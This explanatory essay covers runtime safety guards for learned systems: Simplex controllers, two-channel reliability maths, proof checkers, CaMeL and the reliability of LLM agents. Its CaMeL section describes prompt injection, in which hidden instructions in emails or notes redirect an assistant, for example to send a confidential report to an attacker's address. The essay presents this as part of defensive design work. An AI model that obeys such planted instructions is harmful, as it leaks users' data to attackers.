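The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has a high-performance controller, a simple controller and a rule for switching between them. The high-performance controller normally runs the system and may be learned. The simple controller may be slow or clumsy, but engineers have verified that it can return the system to safety from a known range of situations. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation at the same university, explains that the combination keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the high-performance one.

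The switching rule only has to establish whether the simple controller could still recover after the high-performance controller's command. It doesn't have to establish whether the command is a good one, which may be impossible for a physical system. If the simple controller could recover, the command gets "the benefit of doubt", as Sha (2008) puts it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. If not, the simple controller takes over. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the rule, and that both must run on time. Engineers therefore usually isolate them from the complex software with the kind of partitioning that aircraft computers use.

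For the shuttle, the simple controller is full braking. At 5 meters a second, suppose that 0.4 seconds pass before the brakes take hold, and that they then slow the shuttle by 2.5 meters per second squared. It needs

5 × 0.4 + 5² / (2 × 2.5) = 2 + 5 = 7 meters

to stop. If the guard waited until a pedestrian was 5 meters ahead, the shuttle would still be moving at about 3.2 meters a second when it reached them.

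The guard also has to allow for its own delays. Suppose it measures the distance ten times a second and takes up to 0.1 seconds to process each measurement. After a measurement that looks safe, up to 0.2 seconds can pass before the next result is ready. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) prove in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that a monitor warns in time if it looks ahead by the stopping time plus two measuring intervals, provided each check finishes within one interval. The shuttle covers another meter in 0.2 seconds, so the guard has to brake when the measured distance falls below 8 meters.

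This assumes that the pedestrian stands still. Someone walking toward the shuttle at 1.5 meters a second would cover 3.9 meters before it stopped, which raises the threshold to almost 12 meters. A guard that allows for this will brake more often for people who would not have entered the shuttle's path. If someone steps out 3 meters ahead, the shuttle can stop in time only if it is already driving slowly, whatever the threshold. At 2 meters a second, it can stop in 1.6 meters.

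### A learned controller on a sidewalk

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, tested the design on a simulated delivery robot that has to stay within 1 meter of its planned path. A neural network steered the robot. The simple controller was a conventional one that aims at a point 1 meter ahead on the path and has a top speed of 0.5 meters a second. To find out when the simple controller could recover, they simulated it from 11,907 starting positions on each of 100 random paths. They also built a deliberately bad version of the network by stopping its training early.

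These are the results on a square track with sharp turns, where each controller drove 30 times:

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained network | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained network with guard | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained network | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained network with guard | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Simple controller alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

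The guard kept both networks within the limit, which neither managed alone. But the guarded robots were hardly faster than the simple controller and strayed further from the path, so the networks added almost nothing on this track. One reason is that the simple controller drove the robot for at least 12.45 seconds after each intervention. On a gently curving track, the fully trained network kept its speed of about 0.54 meters a second, compared with 0.50 for the simple controller.

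The worst distance with the guard, 0.936 meters, was also larger than the 0.681 meters the analysis had predicted. Jäger and colleagues explain that the random paths in their analysis did not include such sharp turns.

A follow-up on a real robot found a larger gap between analysis and practice. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used a guard that predicts where the robot will be shortly and switches if the robot could no longer recover from there. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the analysis, looking 0.05 seconds ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 meter. On the real robot, with deliberate steering faults, the same guard let it stray between 5 and 11 meters. Looking 0.5 seconds ahead worked in most set-ups, but only 0.75 seconds worked in all of them.

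The equations left out effects such as wheel slip, so the guard's verification did not fully apply to the robot. Engineers therefore have to test even a verified guard on the real vehicle. With a lookahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot then followed an urban route, controlled by a network trained to copy a human driver. It stayed within 0.42 meters of the path in all three runs, and the guard intervened briefly about once per run.

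### Guards in aircraft

The F-16 fighter has carried a guard called Auto GCAS, for automatic ground collision avoidance, since 2014. It predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up at about 5 g. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving about a dozen jets and their pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016.

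Auto GCAS guards a human pilot, whom nobody can verify either. Sha makes the same comparison with a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, and its designers don't need a theory of how patients behave.

According to Sha, the Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement for software, with a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

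### A guard that may contain no faults

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code. Its engineers only had to show that it fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, because nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, work out how much such a backup improves reliability. They call the backup perfect if its design will never cause a dangerous failure, and they assign a probability to it being imperfect.

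Let p_A be the probability that the main channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the guard is imperfect. If the guard is perfect, the system works even when the main channel fails. If the guard is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main channel does. The system can then fail only if the main channel fails and the guard is imperfect, so

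P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The multiplication is valid here because p_B is the probability that the guard contains a fault. Multiplying would be a mistake if p_B were the probability that the guard fails on a given pedestrian, as it would be for a second detector. Whether the guard contains a fault is the same for every pedestrian, so knowing that it has one gives no information about whether the network will miss the next person. The result therefore doesn't assume that the two channels fail independently.

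If the shuttle's perception component misses 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the guard is imperfect, both miss the same pedestrian on at most

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

of demands. That is one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, compared with one in 100 hours without the guard and one in 2,000 with the second detector. It is still 1,000 times the target.

This figure averages over two possibilities. The guard has a 99% chance of catching every miss and a 1% chance of having a fault, in which case it may catch none. Every shuttle in a fleet would carry the same guard, so they would all share any fault in it.

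For the result to hold, the guard must be able to make the system safe by itself, and it should share as little as possible with the main channel. Perfection must cover the guard's whole design, including how it uses its sensors. A proof that its code meets a specification is good evidence, but the specification may be wrong. A guard that fails even once in its final tests is imperfect, and engineers have to replace it. The figure for the main channel must come from tests that resemble real use.

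The people estimating the two probabilities also have to consider whether their doubts about the two channels are connected. For example, if the main channel fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the guard's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability for causes common to both channels. They suggest 10⁻⁵, a limit recommended for British nuclear systems, which brings the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even if the guard had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵.

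A different method is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". It avoids the allowance but gives only a level of confidence. Assessors who are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that p_B is too, can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million.

p_B is the hardest number to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing them. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" guard, which fails so rarely that it is practically equivalent to a perfect one.

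### When the guard has to see

A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace is an ideal case for a guard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that learned software can fly the drone in any way, because the guard needs only the drone's position and the boundary. A conventional navigation system supplies the position, people have specified the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can turn the drone back. Auto GCAS has the same advantage, since the terrain is fixed and mapped.

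A guard for a car in traffic needs to know where other people are, and if that information comes from the car's own learned perception component, that component's errors will affect the guard too. On the shuttle, even a perfectly verified guard that used the same list of pedestrians as the planner could catch the planner's mistakes but could not detect pedestrians the perception component had missed. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping a safe distance from other road users. It would also apply to Waymo's validation layer if that layer relies on the same perception. Zheng and colleagues, who propose a Simplex-style guard for vehicles that use large pretrained models, also expect perception errors to reach the model of the surroundings that the guard uses.

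Engineers can give the guard its own sensor and avoid learned perception. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this for a small rover that a neural network drives along corridors. The guard uses only lidar. It discards points above the rover's height and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees on each side. As obstacles get closer, it limits the speed to 1.5 meters a second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The guard also ran on a protected part of the computer, so it still limited the speed when a simulated attacker doubled the network's commands.

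But a lidar guard is perfect only if it detects every pedestrian, and that depends on conditions such as fog. Littlewood and Rushby explain that how well a sensor reading matches the real event varies from one demand to the next. It therefore has to be measured as a reliability, and engineers cannot include it in the claim of perfection. For the shuttle, let q be the probability that the lidar fails to register a pedestrian whom the camera network has missed. The limit becomes

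10⁻³ × (10⁻² + q).

If q is 5%, this is 6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous failure in 1,700 hours. The sensor causes most of these failures, so making the guard's program more trustworthy would hardly help. The engineers still have to measure how often two sensors miss the same person.

A simple guard also covers only some dangers. Emergency braking addresses collisions straight ahead, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also report American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking systems prevented some rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent a car from hitting the side of another at an intersection.

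They suggest using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. For example, a car might use radar and emergency braking in traffic, and cameras with conventional image processing to control its speed on highways. Another component would then have to recognize which conditions apply. They think this may be simple enough to do without learning. Engineers can also change the task. A shuttle on its own isolated track would not need sophisticated perception, but it might be of little use to a town that wanted a shuttle on its ordinary streets.

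### False alarms and unsafe fallbacks

The shuttle's guard checks for obstacles 36,000 times an hour. If one check in a million detects an obstacle that isn't there, the shuttle will brake hard unnecessarily about every 28 hours. The perception component misses a pedestrian about every 100 hours, so more than three in four of the guard's interventions would be false alarms. Each false alarm could throw a standing passenger to the floor or cause a cyclist to hit the back of the shuttle.

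Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the guard less sensitive, but this weakens its protection. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a 2-meter-wide corridor. Uber's one-second delay before braking was also meant to reduce false alarms. The designers of Auto GCAS wrote down that the system must first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until almost any attentive pilot would already have pulled up.

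Another option is a middle layer that acts earlier and more gently than the emergency guard. Nuclear plants have one between the ordinary controls and the emergency shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car whose main software correctly recognizes a cardboard box in the road and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard can't identify the box, so it would brake hard at the last moment. A more cautious learned component in the middle layer, also unable to identify the box, could have changed lanes well before then. This layer doesn't need strong assurance, because its purpose is to make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate. But the main software also has to avoid safe maneuvers that would trigger the guard, so engineers have to design the layers together.

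A guard can also work as designed and still make things worse. In 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, a monitor on their Airbus A300 received accurate data showing the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. The monitor's designers had considered such rates impossible and treated them as a sign of faulty electronics, so it triggered a reset that blanked the main instrument displays for a while. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there, because the condition it checked was a poor sign of the fault it was meant to detect, and a false alarm was very dangerous.

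In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer had not been passing its commands to the pumps. An independent device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning system ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They think a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of false alarms. They also think the conditions that a guard checks should come from the safety case for the whole system, because the mistake is often in the requirements for a single component.

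The safest fallback depends on the system. A reactor can shut down and a shuttle can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. On an aircraft, a guard that switches off a faulty component helps only if something else can do that component's job.

### Checking proofs instead of trusting the prover

A guard works better when it can examine the whole output and rejecting that output does no harm. Sha gives the example of a fast sorting program that nobody has been able to verify. A small verified component lets the program rearrange the items in a list, but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The final output is therefore always correct, however the fast sorting is done.

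Proof checkers apply this idea to mathematics. In a language such as Lean, each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Because the kernel rejects invalid proofs, the author can use any method to find a proof and can try again after each failure. An AI model that finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts is therefore still useful, whereas a pedestrian detector that succeeded that rarely would be worthless.

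The kernel has to be correct. If a fault makes it accept some false proofs, a model that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to produce one of them. Littlewood and Rushby's worst-case assumption, that an imperfect guard fails whenever the main channel does, is then less pessimistic. Running a second, independently written checker reduces the risk that a fault goes unnoticed, as it does for network verifiers.

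A proof checker cannot establish whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Two 2026 results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, show how much the exact statement matters. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds. Nobody has to trust the agents, because a computer has checked the proof. But the theorem allows a smooth outside force on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for a fluid with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Both theorems are true and a computer can check both proofs, but a person has to read the statements to tell which question each one answers.

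### Code that comes with a proof

AI models can also write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and a checker then accepts or rejects the pair. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on thousands of formal specifications in three languages. The models produced code with an accepted proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures don't show which language is best. Models have also improved a great deal since. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, because the checker rejects the code before anyone uses it.

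The main risk is a weak specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a checker would accept a proof that it does. This is why Sha's guard also prevents the program from adding or deleting items. A model that writes both the specification and the code can make the same kind of mistake, or leave out a requirement that is hard to prove. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend treating models as assistants that propose specifications, and checking each proposal against the system's requirements and observed behavior.

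For the shuttle, a model could write the planner or the guard along with a proof that it meets its specification. This would make it easier to justify a low probability that the guard is imperfect. It would not help with the perception component, because that component has no full specification.

### Fixed rules around a language model

Language models that act for a user have a similar problem with perception, since they have to read text that other people wrote. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Developers can train a model to resist these attacks, but as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes, training gives no formal guarantee, and attackers can adapt.

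*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which puts a conventional program, an interpreter, between language models and the actions they can take. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and documents but cannot send messages, make payments or delete anything. The interpreter runs the short program and records where each piece of data came from. Before every action, it checks the action against fixed rules about where data may go.

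For example, a user might ask an assistant to send a report to the address in their meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could replace the address with their own. The interpreter tracks that the address came from the notes, and a rule can forbid sending a confidential report to an address from such a source. The rule works even if the attacker completely deceives the second model, because it depends on where the address came from, not on the model's judgment.

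Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Some tasks don't fit the design. For example, if the user asks the assistant to do whatever an email requests, the first model can't write the program because it never sees the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss in performance "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

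People still have to write the rules, and strict ones cause false alarms. If the interpreter prompts the user to approve every doubtful action, the user may start approving them without checking. The rules also cover only where data goes, not whether it is true. If an attacker puts a false figure in an email, CaMeL can stop that figure from determining where money is sent, but the second model may still include it in a summary, and the user may believe it.

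## Building a reliable process from language-model steps

A guard such as CaMeL limits the harm a language model can do, but it doesn't help the model finish its task. An agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools, may need hundreds of steps to fix a program or process an insurance claim, and it can make a mistake at each one.

### Multiplying the success of each step

If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. Patel and colleagues calculate that a model getting 99% of steps right would complete 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks.

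Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

n = ln s / ln p.

A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Raising per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer.

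Real models depart from this formula in several ways. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that misreads a requirement early tends to get everything that depends on it wrong. Suppose a model writes lists of ten items and 90% of all items are correct. If errors were independent, only about 35% of the lists would be perfect. But if every error came from a misreading that spoiled a whole list, 90% of the lists would be perfect and the rest would be entirely wrong.

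A model can also detect and repair its mistakes. If a software test catches nine in ten mistakes and the model fixes each one it catches, the accuracy of each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. But accuracy can fall as a task goes on, and then an estimate based on single-step accuracy is too optimistic.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these effects. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 words. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no outside knowledge.

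When models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, the best one, Qwen3-32B, was almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% would have been. The models were nearly perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers, so most of the difficulty was in keeping track of the total.

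The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a perfect record, small models were still less accurate than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. Even the large models got worse when the record contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain another.

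Self-conditioning starts only after a mistake, so it cannot reduce the chance of a perfect run. It matters when a task can tolerate a few mistakes or when there is time to correct one. The steering networks that drifted from the center of the lane had a similar problem.

Qwen3 models trained in step-by-step reasoning did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Telling a model to check its work was less successful. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but checking used so much text that they reached their length limit sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting old turns from the record helped, but this is possible only when later steps don't need them.

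Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 additions. Both models are now more than a year old.

Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failures from three benchmarks with more realistic tasks, such as online shopping. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that the correct steps in such tasks are often a matter of opinion.

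### What a 50% time horizon means

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks in human working time instead of steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months. To complete such long tasks, models must either make very few mistakes or repair most of them.

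A model fails half of all tasks at its 50% horizon, so a higher success rate requires shorter tasks. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of task length, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The real drop can be steeper. For GPT-5, METR's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a constant rate would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's actual figure was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

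On the same assumption, a 27-hour horizon at 50% shrinks to 23 minutes at 99%. To meet the shuttle's target of one failure in 100 million tasks, the model would have to be limited to tasks of about a thousandth of a second. That last figure is meaningless as a prediction, because nobody can extrapolate that far from measurements at 50%. Engineers who need a low failure probability have to measure it directly, and the 3/n rule applies as usual. The horizon also counts all failures equally, whether the model gave up or deleted a customer's files.

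Success half the time is still very useful when something like a proof checker can test the result and failed attempts do no harm.

The horizons are uncertain. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR's older test had few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions about how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. After reanalyzing 228 tasks, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than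 from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Results on checkable tasks may not carry over to work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is enormous. By Naam's estimate, extrapolating METR's trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest 9 to 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, since the 26.7 hours comes from a general index of model capability instead of METR's own tests, and some employee requests may be vague or impossible to fulfill. Still, it is a good reason to measure success on the tasks an agent will actually do.

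### A million steps without a mistake

Longer tasks don't necessarily require a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The model made about one mistake per 1,000 moves, so a single run would almost certainly have failed early.

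The MAKER system makes a separate call to the model for each move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then uses that answer as the starting point for the next move.

To calculate how well this works, suppose that there is only one wrong answer and that each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If we swap right and wrong votes, we get an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, and the second has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

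1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

These are the results for p = 0.99:

| Required lead k | The wrong answer wins once in | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 steps | practically zero |
| 2 | 9,800 steps | practically zero |
| 3 | 970,000 steps | 36% |
| 4 | 96 million steps | 99% |

Increasing the required lead by one vote raises the chance of success from 36% to 99%. Each further vote added to the lead makes a wrong decision 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

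The method depends on small steps. If each sample covered 1,000 moves instead of one, only about one sample in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would need a huge number of samples before the right answer took the lead.

In the experiment, k was 3 and all 1,048,575 moves were correct. MAKER also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused.

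### When the samples share a mistake

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The right move depends only on the current position and the previous move, so no step requires a long memory. Every step is about equally hard, and answers are short enough to compare exactly. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could measure p before choosing k. A few lines of conventional code would solve the puzzle too. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a very long procedure.

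They also supplied the strategy themselves. If it had contained an error, the model would have followed the same wrong instruction in every sample, and the vote would have selected the wrong move.

Some steps were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Suppose that at one of the million steps the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. With k = 4, the right answer wins only 16% of the time. With k = 10, it wins less than 2% of the time, so requiring a larger lead makes the result worse. Rewording the prompt for each sample or using different models might help, although separately developed language models often make the same mistakes.

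Voting can also add little when a model is bad at a step. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote among several samples from a Gemma 3 model barely improved its accuracy, while letting it reason step by step helped a lot.

Most practical tasks don't come with a list of small steps. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version in which models also propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals, and they reported promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication has a known procedure and one right answer. Two good plans for a software project will rarely match word for word, so the system would need a way to judge which plans are equivalent, and that judgment could also be wrong.

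Dividing a task can also lose information. In one test, Freeman and colleagues had GPT-5 extract the facts from a complicated request and then write an answer from those facts alone. GPT-5, which also served as the judge, preferred this answer to one from a single direct call in only 34 of 100 trials. The extraction step probably left out details that the answer needed, as hand-designed interfaces can in driving systems. An improved version won 8 of 10 trials. These figures are only a rough guide because GPT-5 was judging its own answers.

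### Several agents on one task

Developers can give several agents different roles instead of calling one model many times, which sometimes prevents a mistake from spreading. Freeman and colleagues noticed that when one agent did several analyses in a single call, an error in an early one carried over into the rest. They then compared that single agent with four agents that each did one analysis, and a judge preferred the four agents in 80 of 100 trials.

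But every message between agents can carry a mistake. In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four ways of organizing a group, across 180 combinations of design, model and task. On financial analysis, which agents can divide and work on in parallel, a group with a central coordinator did about 81% better than the single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. By the study's own measure, agents that worked separately without checking each other amplified errors about 17 times, while groups with a coordinator amplified them about four times.

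A larger collection of failures supports the same conclusion. Mert Cemri and colleagues annotated more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure, including misunderstandings between agents and missing checks of the final result. Patel and colleagues quote the Cemri team's observation that the same model often did better alone.

Errors spread easily when agents treat each other's statements as facts. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an experiment by Xie and colleagues in which one planted error caused widespread failure in a group of agents. Adding a layer that tracked the origin of claims raised the rate of successful defense from 32% to 89%. A coordinator or reviewer is therefore most useful when it can check a claim against its source before other agents build on it. If it sees only the other agents' summaries,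 it may approve the same mistake.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Most tests of agents report the share of tasks completed in one run. Suppose two customer-service agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One always succeeds on the same 80% and fails on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. A company could assign the first agent only the tasks it can do. Given five identical requests, the second would complete all of them only 33% of the time, and nobody could tell in advance which request would fail.

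Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures that separate such cases. They use "reliability" broadly, to cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and the harm its failures cause. To measure consistency, they run each task five times and calculate

(2q − 1)²,

where q is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

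Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and working with files. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the remaining 26.

Accuracy rose much more than reliability over those two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed when repeating a task they had just completed, although the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness where they could. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to approach a task.

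Most agents handled simulated technical faults well, such as a tool that failed to respond, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. On average, newer models stated their confidence more accurately. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which a company needs if it wants to send doubtful cases to a person.

Rule violations also became less common. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

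The study covers only two benchmarks and one software setup for each, and a language model judged the violations. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest available. The measures should stay useful longer than the scores, since a developer can apply them to any agent by running each task several times.

### Incidents in deployed systems

Paul and Nandy collected 150 reports of failures in systems that combine language models with other software. Of these, 97 came from public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies that remain anonymous. They sorted the incidents by where the failure started:

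| Where the failure started | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents | 38 | An outdated search index returns irrelevant documents |
| Generation of text | 31 | The model invents facts when its documents are poor |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up the whole system |
| Orchestration, which decides what runs when | 28 | The system repeats a failed step endlessly |
| Integration between components | 24 | Two components use different data formats |

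In one case, a scheduled job changed the model that encodes documents for search but not the one that encodes users' questions. The search still returned documents, but most were irrelevant. The language model wrote fluent answers from them, and nobody noticed the problem for nine days. In another, a system kept retrying after a badly formatted reply and spent $2,400 over a weekend.

About half of the incidents were silent, meaning the system produced wrong output while all its routine checks passed. People took an average of 4.2 days to discover these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true average is probably higher, because the collection leaves out failures that nobody has discovered.

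The collection includes only incidents that involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or triggered an emergency call. Paul and Nandy conclude in workshop slides that such systems fail "at boundaries between components, not within them". The collection cannot establish this, because it excludes systems with a single AI component and classifies every failure by the boundary where it started. It also omits the number of successful runs, so nobody can calculate a failure probability from it.

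Paul and Nandy then built a test system with six components and deliberately introduced 23 kinds of fault, 100 times each. Circuit breakers, which stop calling a component after repeated errors and return a prepared fallback, reduced the average spread of a fault from 3.8 components to 0.4. Giving each component its own memory and connections reduced the proportion of requests affected from 78% to 28%. Systems with at least three of the five protections recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for those with only basic monitoring. Many companies already retry failed calls automatically, so the gain over ordinary practice may be smaller. The faults also came from the same list of failures that the protections were meant to address, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar faults.

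Two of the protections check what passes between components. A typed interface defines the exact format of each message, and a program rejects any message that doesn't match. This prevented 92% of the integration failures in the tests. It catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but it accepts a wrong number in the right format. Paul and Nandy also credit it with preventing a failure in which rounding changed 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001. That is doubtful, because a format check would accept both values, and standard 64-bit arithmetic stores them as the same number.

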